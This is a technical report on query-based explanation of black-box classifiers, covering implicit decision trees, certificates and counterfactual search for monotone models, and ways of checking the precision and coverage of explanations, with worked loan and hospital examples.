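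T can be much larger than the s-leaf tree that inspired it, and this will probably be hard to fix. A program that always provided a tree of s leaves would supply an efficient test for closeness to trees of exactly s leaves. Blanc and colleagues show that such a test would solve the open problem of finding these trees in polynomial time when all instances are equally likely.

Random sampling could cause two customers to receive paths from different trees. In the payment model, the buyer's country and the card's country have exactly the same score, so one run may put the buyer's country at the root and the next may put the card's country there, only because the runs drew different samples.

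The program in the paper avoids this by storing each test it chooses and reusing it when a later instance reaches the same node. Storage doesn't help if several computers handle instances separately, so Blanc and colleagues also describe a version that stores nothing and instead has all the computers share one random string. To estimate the scores at a node, each computer takes its random instances from the string in the same order and overwrites the features already fixed on the path. The estimates then depend only on the model, the settings, the node and the string, so every computer chooses the same test at the same node. Restarting a random-number generator from the same seed at every node has this effect in ordinary software.

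The string keeps the answers consistent with one another but doesn't make them more accurate. It fixes the tree only while the model stays the same. If the owner updates the model between two requests, the paths may not belong to the same tree, so an auditor should record the model's version along with the seed and the settings.

### Requesting other parts of the tree

The same operations can provide more than one path. Blanc and colleagues list the first few layers of the tree, the subtree below a chosen node, and the combined paths of several instances. The table shows the number of queries needed in a tree of depth 20, excluding those for the leaves' outputs. It assumes 2,000 queries per node, which was enough for the payment model.

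| Part requested | Nodes computed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Top three layers | 7 | 14,000 |
| One complete path | 20 | 40,000 |
| Three layers below a node at depth 10 | 17 | 34,000 |
| Where two instances part, if the sixth test separates them | 6 | 12,000 |
| Every test in the tree | 1,048,575 | about 2.1 billion |

The top layers show which features are most important to the model as a whole, as measured by the rule. A regulator could start there, find a branch that tests something unexpected, and request the layers below it. The order of the features along each path is also informative, because each feature has the highest estimated score given the answers before it.

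Blanc and colleagues treat two instances as similar if they share many tests before their paths separate. This can differ a lot from ordinary similarity. Applicants 011 and 111 differ only in check 1 and both get the loan, but they separate at the root if the root tests check 1. Two applicants who differ in dozens of features stay together to the end if no test on their path involves any of those features. The measure helps show whether the tree separates two people and by which test, though a different tree for the same model could separate them at a different point.

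All these parts are consistent, unlike the loan model's anchors, which don't fit into any single tree. In the implicit tree, the path for applicant 110 uses checks 1 and 2, and the paths for 101 and 011 use all three checks. Some of these explanations are longer than the anchors, but together they describe one policy.

### Limits and later work

The guarantee assumes that every feature is binary and that all instances are equally likely, which is seldom close to true of real data. If we code nationality as 50 yes-or-no features and draw each one by a coin flip, people have about 25 nationalities on average. Coding age as "over 30", "over 40" and "over 50" makes half of the eight combinations impossible. The scores and the certificate's error then both reflect the model's behaviour on applicants who can't exist.

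In 2021, Blanc and colleagues wrote that they didn't think such a guarantee needed these assumptions. Smyth's theorem already covers independent features with any number of values, and the link between implicit trees and certificates holds for any distribution. The obstacle is the analysis of the greedy tree. A year later, in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc and colleagues called the tree's errors and the uniform distribution significant limitations inherent to the earlier proof technique. They overcame these limitations only for monotone models, where an implicit tree can match the model without error.

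Research on learning offers another possible route. *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (2023) adapts algorithms designed for equally likely instances to distributions that a shallow decision tree can represent. It uses such a tree to divide the input space into regions where instances are roughly equally likely, then runs the original algorithm in each region. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) does this using only random examples, whereas the 2023 method also needed samples from chosen parts of the distribution. Placing an implicit tree in each region, below the tree that defines the regions, would still produce a single decision tree. However, the extra tests at the top would lengthen every explanation, and someone would have to prove that the guarantee still holds.

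The guarantee also holds for only a fraction 1 − δ of instances, and the failures could all fall on one small group of applicants. The final check usually returns nothing for a failed instance, so an investigator can at least look for groups that often get no explanation.

Paths in the 2021 method can also be longer than necessary, because each contains exactly k tests, where k is a depth set in advance. With k = 10, a customer in the payment example would receive the two countries and eight other features chosen at random. An investigator can avoid most of these extra features by ending a path as soon as nearly all sampled instances at the node get the same output, or by removing features from the finished set one at a time and repeating the check in step 4 after each removal.

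The 2021 paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how long the paths are on real models, how often the final check fails, or whether people find the explanations useful. *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers by Implicitly Learning Decision Trees* (Lange, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, combines this method with the one for counterfactuals. It states the same bounds, with running time polynomial in d and C and certificates of size polynomial in C. The abstract reports no implementation.

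Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, still cite the 2021 theorem as the main positive result for arbitrary black boxes, but they note that its generality makes the explanations larger and less precise. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) observes that most work on explanations of this kind requires access to the model's internals. It singles out anchors among the methods that don't, although anchors is only a heuristic.

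Koriche and Bounia's own method is the closest thing to an experimental test. It also makes queries and looks for interactions between features, and it handles features with more than two values, provided they are independent. Instead of finding a path for each instance, it chooses one set of at most k features for the whole model, so that two random instances that agree on those features are as likely as possible to get the same output. This is equivalent to a tree that tests the same k features on every path. For the loan model, whichever two checks are chosen, two random instances that agree on them get the same output 75% of the time.

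On artificial models that compute the parity of a few hidden features, the method found the best set in all 130 runs. A greedy search that adds one feature at a time found it in 7 of 120 runs with at least two hidden features. In another test, one obvious feature determines the output half the time and a hidden parity determines it otherwise. The greedy search picked the obvious feature and usually stopped there, because no other feature helped by itself. A search using noise scores would not stall there. With two features in the parity and p = 0.1, the obvious feature scores 0.023 and each hidden feature scores 0.021, rising to 0.045 in the branch where the parity determines the output.

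The results on nine real datasets were much closer. Koriche and Bounia's method found the exact optimum in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211, and the greedy search's error was never more than 1.8 percentage points above the best possible. Interactions that a one-step search cannot detect at all may therefore be rare in ordinary tabular models, which weakens the practical case for using noise scores instead of simpler rules. Koriche and Bounia's method was also much slower. With five features to choose, it took between 4 and 41 minutes per run on the datasets reported in detail, while the greedy search took a fraction of a second.

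These experiments also show that such proofs can require far more samples than a method needs in practice. Koriche and Bounia used a hundredth of the samples their theorem requires, and their method didn't fail once in 600 runs on a parity function with some wrong outputs mixed in. The implicit tree might also do well with far fewer queries than its theory requires, but this has to be tested. A trial would take little compute. With a depth of 10 and 2,000 queries per node, one explanation takes about 21,000 queries including the final check, roughly twice as many as LORE, the local-tree method that generates its own neighbourhood of inputs.

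## Exact paths and nearest counterfactuals for monotone models

The implicit tree in the previous section only approximates the model, and its guarantee assumes that all instances are equally likely. If the model is monotone, meaning that its output never falls when a feature value rises, a program can follow one path through an exact tree without that assumption. It can also find the nearest counterfactuals, which are the altered instances that get a different output with the fewest changes.

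### Recognising a leaf with two queries

For an arbitrary model, confirming that a node is a leaf may take a query for every combination of values of the free features, the ones the path hasn't tested. With 40 free yes/no features, that is about a trillion queries. For a monotone model, two queries are enough, one with all the free features at their lowest values and one with them all at their highest. Every other combination lies between these two, so its output can't be below the first output or above the second. If the two outputs are the same, the node is a leaf.

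In the loan model, if an applicant passes check 1 and fails check 2, the two queries are 100 and 101. The model declines 100 and approves 101, so the path continues. If the applicant passes checks 1 and 2, the queries are 110 and 111. The model approves both, so the path ends.

The shortcut can fail if the model isn't monotone. If 0 and 1 stand for the two countries in the card-payment example, the model flags neither 00 nor 11, because in both cases the buyer and the card come from the same country. The root would therefore look like a leaf marked "don't flag", although the model flags half of all combinations.

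### Which models are monotone

Monotone models are common where people expect a feature to move the output in only one direction. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. If a feature pushes the output down, as missed payments do in a model that approves loans, the investigator can simply reverse its scale.

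Usually the model's owner has to build monotonicity in. XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, has a setting that constrains the model's output to be increasing (1) or decreasing (−1) in a given feature. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compares boosted trees with and without such constraints on five credit-risk datasets, including data on consumer loans and corporate bankruptcies. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) lists monotone versions of neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and several other kinds of model.

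For neural networks, it matters how the owner made the model monotone. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes hard monotonicity, which the network's structure guarantees, from soft monotonicity, which training encourages by penalising violations. The penalties usually apply only to examples from the dataset, so the network may still violate monotonicity on unusual inputs. The two-query test sets every free feature to an extreme value at once, which produces very unusual inputs, so soft monotonicity is a poor basis for the test.

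Someone with the parameters can use a solver to check whether a finished network is monotone, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* classifies this check as co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An outsider with only queries can disprove monotonicity by finding one instance whose output falls when a feature rises. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is monotone, so the outsider has to rely on what the owner discloses about the model's design.

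Many models aren't monotone. Brightening a pixel can make a photograph look more or less like a dog, depending on the rest of the picture. Other models are monotone in only some features. A lender's model, for example, might be monotone in income but not in age. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) cites 2010 work on such partially monotone networks. If u yes/no features with no monotonicity constraint are still free, the leaf test needs two queries for each of their 2^u combinations, or 64 queries for five features. The investigator can instead fix these features at the applicant's values, but then the explanation covers only applicants who share those values.

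### Trimming a certificate

Monotonicity also gives every instance a certificate to start from. Applicant 101 is approved, and the passes on checks 1 and 3 are a certificate because changing the failed check 2 to a pass can't turn an approval into a refusal. In general, the passed checks certify an approval and the failed checks certify a refusal.

These certificates may be much longer than necessary. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, describe how to shorten them with an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1988. For an approval, it works as follows:

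1. Start with all the applicant's passes.
2. Choose one pass and query the instance that has the other remaining passes and fails everything else.
3. If the model still approves, drop the chosen pass. Otherwise, keep it for good.
4. Repeat until every pass has had one trial.

For applicant 111, the first query is 011. The model approves, so the algorithm drops check 1. The model refuses the next two queries, 001 and 010, so checks 2 and 3 stay. The algorithm never needs to test a check twice, because if removing a pass leads to a refusal, removing it when fewer other passes remain does too. A model with n features therefore takes at most n queries.

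When the trimming ends, failing any one of the remaining checks would turn the approval into a refusal. The certificate therefore can't have more features than the model's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features in any one instance that can each flip the output on their own. Any certificate must also contain every feature that can flip its instance's output on its own. So for a monotone model the sensitivity equals C, the size of the largest certificate that any instance needs, as Noam Nisan proved in 1989. For the majority of 51 checks, both are 26.

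The same idea works for features with many values and models with several outputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of a model that grades students from marks between 0 and 10. The score is 0.3 times the quiz mark plus 0.6 times the exam mark plus 0.1 times the homework mark, or the mark for an optional project if that is higher. A score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with 10 in both the quiz and the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5 and gets an A.

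The program frees one mark at a time and queries the model with all the free marks at 0 and then at 10. If the two grades differ, it restores the student's own mark and keeps that feature in the certificate.

| Mark on trial | Grade with free marks at 0 | Grade with free marks at 10 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | Keep |
| Exam | E | A | Keep |
| Homework | A | A | Drop |
| Project | A | A | Drop |

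After eight queries, the certificate is the quiz and exam marks.

As with trimming a path, the order of the trials can affect the result, and the certificate isn't necessarily the shortest one. Finding the shortest can take a huge number of queries, even for a monotone model. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) proves this with a model that approves anyone who passes more than k of n checks, and also anyone who passes only the k checks in one hidden set. Suppose an applicant passes all of 20 checks, and k = 10. Any eleven passes are a certificate, but the only certificate with ten is the hidden set. Finding it with a probability above one half takes at least 92,378 queries, and shortens the explanation by only one check.

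### Using fewer queries than features

Angluin's algorithm is slow for models with many features because it changes one feature at a time. Blanc and colleagues prove that every local search has this problem, where a local search is any method in which each query differs from an earlier one by one feature. Suppose an applicant passes all 1,000 of a model's checks, and the model outputs the result of just one of them, but we don't know which. A local search needs 500 queries for an even chance of finding that check, while a method that switches half of the checks to "fail" at once can halve the number of possibilities with every query.

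Their own method builds a certificate up from nothing. It relies on the model's critical probability. Suppose applicants pass each check independently with probability p. As p rises from 0 to 1, so does the probability of approval, and the critical probability is the value of p at which the model approves half of all applicants. It is 0.5 for the loan model and about 0.966 for a model that requires passes on all of 20 checks. With fair coin flips, that second model approves only about one random instance in a million, so a sample would probably contain no approvals at all. At the critical probability, approvals and refusals are equally common, and the sample shows which features matter. The method has four steps:

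1. Estimate the critical probability.
2. Draw instances at that probability and find the feature with the most influence on the output.
3. If the critical probability is at least 0.5, fix this feature to "fail", which raises it. Otherwise, fix the feature to "pass", which lowers it.
4. Repeat on the remaining subfunction until it is constant.

In the loan model, the program might first fix check 1 to "fail". The remaining rule requires passes on checks 2 and 3, so the critical probability rises to √0.5, or about 0.71. Then fixing check 2 to "fail" makes the model refuse everyone, so fails on checks 1 and 2 are a certificate. In general, each step moves the critical probability by at least an amount on the order of 1/C³. The probability must stay between 0 and 1, so the process ends within about C³ steps.

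This certificate may not fit the applicant who wants an explanation, so the program fixes the certificate's features to that applicant's values and repeats the process on the remaining features, up to 2C times. It then trims the result with Angluin's algorithm, which now needs few queries because few features are left. The whole procedure takes on the order of C⁸ · log n queries. This number grows very slowly with the number of features, but C⁸ is a large factor. For 1,000 features, even a model with C = 2 needs about 2,560 queries before constant factors, which is more than Angluin's algorithm needs.

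Gupta and Manoj replaced all this with a binary search. Suppose an applicant passes all of 1,000 checks, and the model approves anyone who passes checks 300 and 700. The program looks for the smallest number s such that passing only the first s checks is enough for approval. Raising s can never turn an approval into a refusal, so the program can find s = 700 by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten queries. Check 700 must be in the certificate, because passing only the checks before it was not enough. The program discards the later checks, keeps 700 as a pass, and searches again from the start of the list, this time finding 300. Passing only these two checks is enough for approval, so the program stops after about 22 queries in total.

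The method takes at most C · (log₂ n + 1) queries, with the logarithm rounded up. Blanc and colleagues had already shown that no method can do much better. For example, a model might approve anyone who passes a particular set of ten checks out of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, and each query gives only a yes or a no, so telling the sets apart takes at least 78 queries. The table compares the methods for C = 10.

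| Method | 1,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin's algorithm | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Critical probability, without constant factors | about 10⁹ | about 2 × 10⁹ |
| Binary search | 110 | 210 |
| Least possible for a method that always succeeds | 78 | 178 |

No method can achieve this for arbitrary models. Suppose a model has 100,000 yes/no features and approves an instance only if 20 of them have one particular combination of values. A single feature is enough to certify a refusal, but it has to be one of those 20. A query has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the right combination, and until one does, the investigator learns almost nothing about which features those are. Blanc and colleagues prove a bound under which even a 50% chance of finding a 20-feature certificate requires more than 500,000 queries. For a monotone model with the same C and the same number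 of features, binary search needs at most 360.

Arbitrary models need on the order of 2^C + C · log n queries. A file of random past decisions has the same limit even when the model is monotone. If approval requires passes on 20 particular checks, the file would need about a million random instances to be likely to contain one approval.

### An exact tree made of blocks

In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc and colleagues use certificates to choose the tests of an exact implicit tree. At the root, the program finds a small certificate, which can belong to any instance. It then tests every feature in that certificate on every branch, and these tests form a block. At the end of the block, it finds a certificate for the remaining subfunction and starts a new block. It also applies the two-query leaf test at each node, so a path can end partway through a block.

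For the loan model, the first certificate might consist of checks 1 and 2. Applicants who pass both or fail both reach a leaf at the end of the first block. For the others, the remaining subfunction is the result of check 3, so check 3 forms a second block. The resulting tree is the six-leaf tree from the start of the report.

Certificates for opposite outputs always share a feature, which limits the number of blocks on a path just as it limits the depth of an exact tree. A block that tests a certificate for approval therefore shortens the largest certificate needed for refusal by at least one feature, and vice versa. The sizes of these two largest certificates add up to at most 2C at the root, and the subfunction is constant once either size reaches zero. No path therefore has more than 2C blocks, which is twice the sensitivity.

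The 2022 tree gets its certificates from the critical-probability method. Each certificate can have on the order of C³ features, which allows a depth on the order of C⁴. Gupta and Manoj's binary search makes the tree shallower. If the program always applies it to the instance whose free features are all at their highest values, every block is a certificate for approval with at most C features. Each block then shortens the certificates for refusal, so there are at most C blocks and the depth is at most C². The search also uses no random sampling, so computers that use the same feature order get the same tree without sharing a random string.

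Exact trees for the majority function on 51 checks are far too large to build, but following any one path with the binary search takes fewer than 500 queries, with up to 357 to find the certificates and up to 104 for the leaf tests.

Every path is an exact certificate, meaning that the check results along it guarantee the model's decision, whatever the mix of real applicants. Angluin's algorithm can remove any unnecessary features from a path. On the path of applicant 101, it drops the failed check 2 without querying the model, because failing a check can't help an applicant get approved.

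### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

An instance's path in an exact tree tests all of its decisive features, the ones that flip the output when changed alone. To find a counterfactual with one change, it is therefore enough to try changing each feature on the path. If none of these changes flips the output, the candidates for a second change are the features on each altered instance's own path.

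Blanc and colleagues turn this into a search that allows a limited number of changes to the instance. At each node, the program uses the original instance with any changes made on the way to that node.

1. Query this altered instance. If its output differs from the original one, report it and leave this branch.
2. If the node is a leaf or the budget is zero, leave the branch.
3. Otherwise, find the feature that the node tests. Follow the branch that keeps the instance's value at no cost, and follow the other branch for one unit of the budget.

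The program starts with a budget of one and raises it by one until the search finds a counterfactual. All smaller budgets have failed by then, so every counterfactual it reports is a nearest one. The paper's pseudocode misprints the loop condition, but the version in the proof is correct.

For applicant 110, whom the loan model approves, a budget of one is enough. The root tests check 1. Changing that pass to a fail gives 010, which the model declines, so the program reports it. Keeping the pass leads to the test of check 2. Changing that pass to a fail gives 100, which the model also declines. Keeping both passes leads to a leaf, so the search ends with 010 and 100 and never tests check 3.

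Applicant 000 needs two changes to get a different decision. A search limited to one change finds no counterfactuals, while a search limited to two finds 110, 101 and 011, the complete set of nearest counterfactuals.

The search can find every nearest counterfactual. Suppose the program follows the path of one and makes a change whenever the counterfactual's value differs from the original. The altered instance then ends in the same leaf as the counterfactual, so it gets the same output. If it had fewer changes, the counterfactual would not be a nearest one, so the two are identical.

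A full list is useful because some changes are impossible. Blanc and colleagues point out that an applicant can work towards a higher income but can't change a history of defaults. The investigator can also rule out impossible changes by fixing the unchangeable features at the applicant's values, since the model is still monotone in the remaining features.

### What the search costs

The obvious alternative is to try each change alone, then every pair, and so on. For a refused applicant who has failed all of 1,000 checks, this takes one query for the original instance, 1,000 for the single changes and 499,500 for the pairs. The tree search with a budget of b takes at most 2(h + 1)^b steps in a tree of depth h. The table uses a depth of 10 and counts only the last round of the tree search.

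| Changes needed | Brute force | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 queries | 22 steps |
| 2 | 500,501 queries | 242 steps |
| 3 | about 167 million queries | 2,662 steps |

A step can take more than one query, because testing for a leaf takes two and choosing a feature can require a new certificate. With two changes, the search has to follow at most 11 paths, the applicant's own and one for each of the ten possible first changes. Binary search finds the certificates for one path in at most 110 queries. If the program stores its results, the total is below 1,500 queries, including the leaf tests and the altered instances. Brute force takes more than 300 times as many.

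For d features, sensitivity S and Δ changes, Blanc and colleagues prove an upper bound of

S^O(Δ) · log d

queries, where brute force needs d^O(Δ). They also prove that some monotone models require at least on the order of S^Ω(Δ) + log d queries, so the search is close to the best possible. The first term comes from a model that examines 20 checks, for example, and approves anyone who passes more than five of them or exactly one hidden set of five. An applicant who fails everything has a single nearest counterfactual, and there are 15,504 sets of five to choose from. A query on the wrong set rules out only that set, so an even chance of success takes at least 7,751 queries. The log d term comes from the model with one hidden check. On that model, a local search again needs a number of queries proportional to d, even though the sensitivity is 1.

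The two bounds do not determine the constant in the exponent, and its value makes a large practical difference. If C is 10, the tree built with binary search can be 100 levels deep, and a search for five changes could take about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps. The method therefore suits models with low sensitivity and instances that need few changes.

The list of answers can also be too long to read. If an applicant must pass a majority of 51 checks and has passed 20, they need six more passes. Any six of the 31 failed checks would be enough, so there are 736,281 nearest counterfactuals.

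Someone who needs only one reasonable suggestion can use a faster method from Marques-Silva and colleagues. It starts with every feature free to change and restores the original values one at a time, keeping each restoration only if a different output remains possible. This takes two queries per feature and leaves a set of changes from which none can be dropped, though it isn't always the smallest possible set. For example, the lender described earlier approves applicants who have a guarantor or pass all nine checks. Suppose an applicant has no guarantor and passes none of the checks. If the method restores the guarantor feature first, the resulting suggestion is to pass all nine checks, although a guarantor would be enough. The size of the set is still an upper limit on the number of changes needed, which helps to decide whether the tree search is practical.

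The survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) lists counterfactuals for monotone models as computable in polynomial time. This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound, because the entry relies on the result by Marques-Silva and colleagues, which concerns sets of changes from which none can be dropped, not the fewest changes. The survey reports that finding the nearest counterfactual is computationally hard for most other kinds of model, including neural networks and forests. Artelt and colleagues suggest that settling for a good counterfactual instead of the best one may often be reasonable.

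### Features with more than two values

For a refused applicant, raising a feature to its maximum helps at least as much as raising it partway. Blanc and colleagues therefore replace each feature with a choice between keeping the applicant's value and raising it to the maximum. For an approved applicant, the choice is between keeping the value and lowering it to the minimum. The resulting model is monotone and has binary features, and its sensitivity is no higher than the original's, so the same search works.

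However, the binary model depends on the applicant's own values, so different applicants generally get different trees. Each applicant's search is correct, but the searches no longer follow paths in one shared tree.

The result is also a list of feature sets that omits how much each feature must change. An applicant may read that raising income is enough, when the program has tried only the highest income on the scale. If changing one feature is enough, a binary search over its values finds the lowest that works, in about ten queries for a scale of 1,000 steps. With two features, many combinations may work, since a larger rise in income may make up for a smaller deposit.

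Counting changed features is a crude measure of effort, because multiplying an income by ten counts as one change, while a small raise and one repaid debt count as two. Blanc and colleagues leave other measures of distance to future work. For now, an investigator who cares about effort can run the search with a slightly larger budget than necessary, work out how much each feature in the returned sets would have to change, and compare how much effort each set would take the applicant.

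## Checking what a path or partial tree establishes

For a monotone model, a path through an exact tree guarantees the output. Most explanations have no such guarantee, and you can't tell how often an explanation holds just by reading it. Anyone who can query the model can find out, whether the explanation is a single path, a rule such as an anchor, or the top few layers of a tree.

### Estimating precision

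The precision of a path or rule is the share of the inputs satisfying it that get the stated output. To estimate it, an investigator takes these steps:

1. Hold the listed features at the values the path requires.
2. Redraw all the other features from a stated distribution.
3. Query the model and record whether the output has changed.
4. Repeat this m times. The estimated precision is the share of outputs that didn't change.

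Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the truth. If p is the true precision and p̂ the estimate from m independent samples, then

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ t] ≤ 2 · exp(−2mt²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for m:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For a margin of ±0.05 with 95% confidence, t and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives ln 40 / 0.005 = 737.8, so the investigator needs 738 samples.

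| Margin | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 185 | 265 |
| ±0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| ±0.02 | 4,612 | 6,623 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 samples are enough for a model with ten features or ten thousand.

If the output changes in 30 of 738 samples, the estimated precision is 95.9%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of five points, so the true precision could be as low as 90.9%, and this doesn't establish a precision of 95%. The margin is that wide because the inequality has to cover the worst case, a precision near 50%. An exact binomial interval is narrower, at roughly 94% to 97%, but still includes values below 95%.

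An investigator who tests 100 paths this way should expect up to five estimates to miss by more than the margin. For 95% confidence in all 100 at once, δ has to be 0.0005 for each path, which takes 1,659 samples per path. The samples should also be separate from those used to find the path. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, uses Hoeffding bounds during the search to decide which candidate rule is best, and the chosen rule may have scored well on those samples by chance.

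Sampling can't prove that a precision is exactly 100%. If none of 738 outputs change, the investigator can be 95% confident only that the error is below about 0.4%. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) measured how often exceptions exist. They had the parameters of several boosted-tree models, so they could use a solver to search the whole input space for an instance that satisfied an anchor but got a different output.

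| Dataset | Anchors with at least one exception |
|---|---|
| Lending | 3.0% |
| Income | 80.5% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 84.4% |
| Rearrest in North Carolina | 99.4% |
| German credit | 99.7% |

In another of their examples, the anchor for a pit viper was the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset fits this rule, yet the model classified it as an amphibian. Anchors aim only for high precision, so exceptions don't refute them, but on four of the five datasets a reader who took an anchor as a guarantee would usually have been wrong. Rules that did guarantee the model's classification were longer. On the German credit data, certificates with no unnecessary features averaged 9.0 features, compared with 2.2 for anchors.

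An investigator who shortens a path needs to estimate its precision again. Izza and colleagues point out that precision can rise or fall when the set of features changes. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) found that allowing longer rules could lower precision when the solver didn't look for the best rule of each length.

### Does the model use the listed features?

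A precise rule can include features the model doesn't use. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of anchors for text, reports that the word "indie" appeared in four anchors for a model that didn't depend on it. This is worse than a redundant test on a tree path, because the feature in that test matters for some other instance.

A whole surrogate can also reproduce a forest's predictions closely while relying on different features. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) found this when comparing 12 ways of summarising a forest on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 benchmark datasets. In the classification simulations, choosing the forest's most typical tree matched its use of features most closely, but a different method did best overall on the classification benchmarks.

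To test a suspicious feature, the investigator can draw 738 random inputs, change only that feature in each, and compare the outputs. This takes 1,476 queries. If no output changes, the feature probably matters for less than 0.4% of inputs drawn this way.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy a path. If all features are independent and all their values equally likely, it equals the product, over the tested features, of

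(number of values the path allows) / (number of possible values).

Each test on a new binary feature halves the coverage, so a path with ten such tests covers 1/1,024 of inputs, or about 0.1%. It supports no claim about the other 99.9%. To see how little it implies about the model as a whole, suppose the path leads to approval, with coverage c and precision τ. The model's overall approval rate must then lie between

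cτ and 1 − c(1 − τ).

For c = 0.1% and τ = 95%, the range is 0.095% to 99.995%. Twenty paths of this length cover at most 2% of inputs, so even a collection of sample explanations may reveal almost nothing about a lender's general policy.

Real coverage can be very different. If applicants pass each of ten checks independently with probability 0.9, the path with ten passes covers 35% of them, and the path with ten fails covers one in ten billion. The investigator can measure real coverage without querying the model by counting the past records that satisfy the path.

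Low coverage matters to a regulator but not to an applicant who wants to know about one decision. *MAnchors* (2025), which describes a faster way to find anchors, uses precision and coverage together to measure how faithful an explanation is.

### What the top layers can support

The top layers apply to every input, but they usually leave the output undecided. Three layers of yes-or-no tests divide the inputs into eight branches. Estimating the approval rate in each branch to within five points takes 738 queries per branch, or 5,904 in total. A branch with a 97% approval rate can serve as a rule that predicts approval with 97% precision. In a branch with a 60% rate, the outcome depends heavily on tests further down.

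Even if a fixed rule put the most important features at the top, features missing from a partial tree may still matter. Suppose a tree always tests the most influential feature, and changing the root's feature would alter the output for 20% of applicants. Changing any other feature would then alter the output for at most 20%. But those applicants could include every member of a group that makes up 20% of the total, and the feature that determines their outcome might not appear until the fourth layer.

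The direction of an effect can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues warn that a trend in a whole population can reverse within its subgroups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a lender's model has these approval rates:

| | With guarantor | Without guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Large loans | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All loans | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

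If the root tests for a guarantor, having one appears to lower the chance of approval by 26 percentage points. But for loans of either size, applicants with a guarantor are ten points more likely to be approved. The reversal occurs because people who ask for large loans, which are approved less often, are more likely to bring a guarantor. It couldn't happen if the investigator had drawn loan size and guarantor independently, since applicants with and without a guarantor would then have the same mix of loan sizes.

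Bastani and colleagues found that their diabetes model generally predicted a lower risk for younger patients, but among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, it predicted a higher risk for the younger ones. A reader who stopped at the first test on age would have missed this reversal.

### Choosing realistic inputs

Precision depends on how the investigator redraws the free features. Redrawing each one independently produces inputs that never occur, such as a medical record of a pregnant man.

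Suppose a hospital's model allows a drug unless the patient is pregnant or has two abnormal blood results. The explanation for the model's decision about one man is "male, so allow the drug". Among all patients, 2% are pregnant. Each abnormal result occurs in 10% of men and 10% of women, and the two always occur together.

| How the investigator redraws the other features | Pregnant | Both results abnormal | Precision |
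|---|---|---|---|
| By fair coin flips | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Independently, at each feature's overall frequency | 2% | 1% | 97.0% |
| As they occur among real men | 0% | 10% | 90.0% |

An investigator who requires a precision of 95% would accept this rule only if they used the second method. That method generates records of pregnant men and misses most of the patients with two abnormal results. More samples wouldn't help, because they would only give a more exact estimate of the wrong quantity.

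Izza and colleagues measured this effect by running the anchors program on decision trees, for which they could calculate precision under uniform inputs by counting. The target was 95%. When the program searched with inputs based on the training data, its rules averaged only 76.8% precision on uniform inputs for an income tree and 32.9% for a tree that diagnosed skin diseases. Searching with uniform inputs raised these averages to 93.7% and 87.2%. Even with uniform inputs, the average reached 95% on only one of seven datasets, so a stated precision is worth checking even when the program searches with the right distribution.

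**Conditional sampling** means drawing the free features as they occur among real inputs that share the fixed ones. The simplest way is to query the model on past records that satisfy the path, but it can be hard to find enough of them. If a path covers 0.1% of 100,000 records, about 100 match, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is nearly 14 percentage points.

With too few matching records, the investigator has to model the distribution. *MCCE* (2021), a method for generating realistic counterfactuals, does this one feature at a time. In the hospital example, it would hold sex fixed, draw an age from the ages found in that sex, then draw pregnancy given sex and age, and then draw the blood results given all three. No man would come out pregnant. In symbols, for free features x₁ to x_q,

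Pr[x₁, …, x_q | fixed] = Pr[x₁ | fixed] · Pr[x₂ | fixed, x₁] · … · Pr[x_q | fixed, x₁, …, x_(q−1)].

*MCCE* estimates each factor with a decision tree fitted to real data, which an outside auditor may not have. Different paths fix different features, so an investigator may have to fit a new set of trees for every path. The estimates are least reliable for rare combinations of feature values, which are typical of long paths, and an early mistake affects every later draw.

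Some compromises take less work. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, add a little random noise to real records that satisfy the path. This keeps most combinations of values plausible but explores only the area near those records. State and colleagues let the user express background knowledge as constraints. A constraint can exclude pregnant men, but it doesn't specify how often two blood results occur together. For photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, got more plausible images by filling the removed parts with content from a generative model instead of blurring them or turning them grey.

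When no method is clearly right, the investigator can estimate precision under two or three distributions and report all the results. If the estimates are close, the choice of distribution probably matters little.

### Repeating the run

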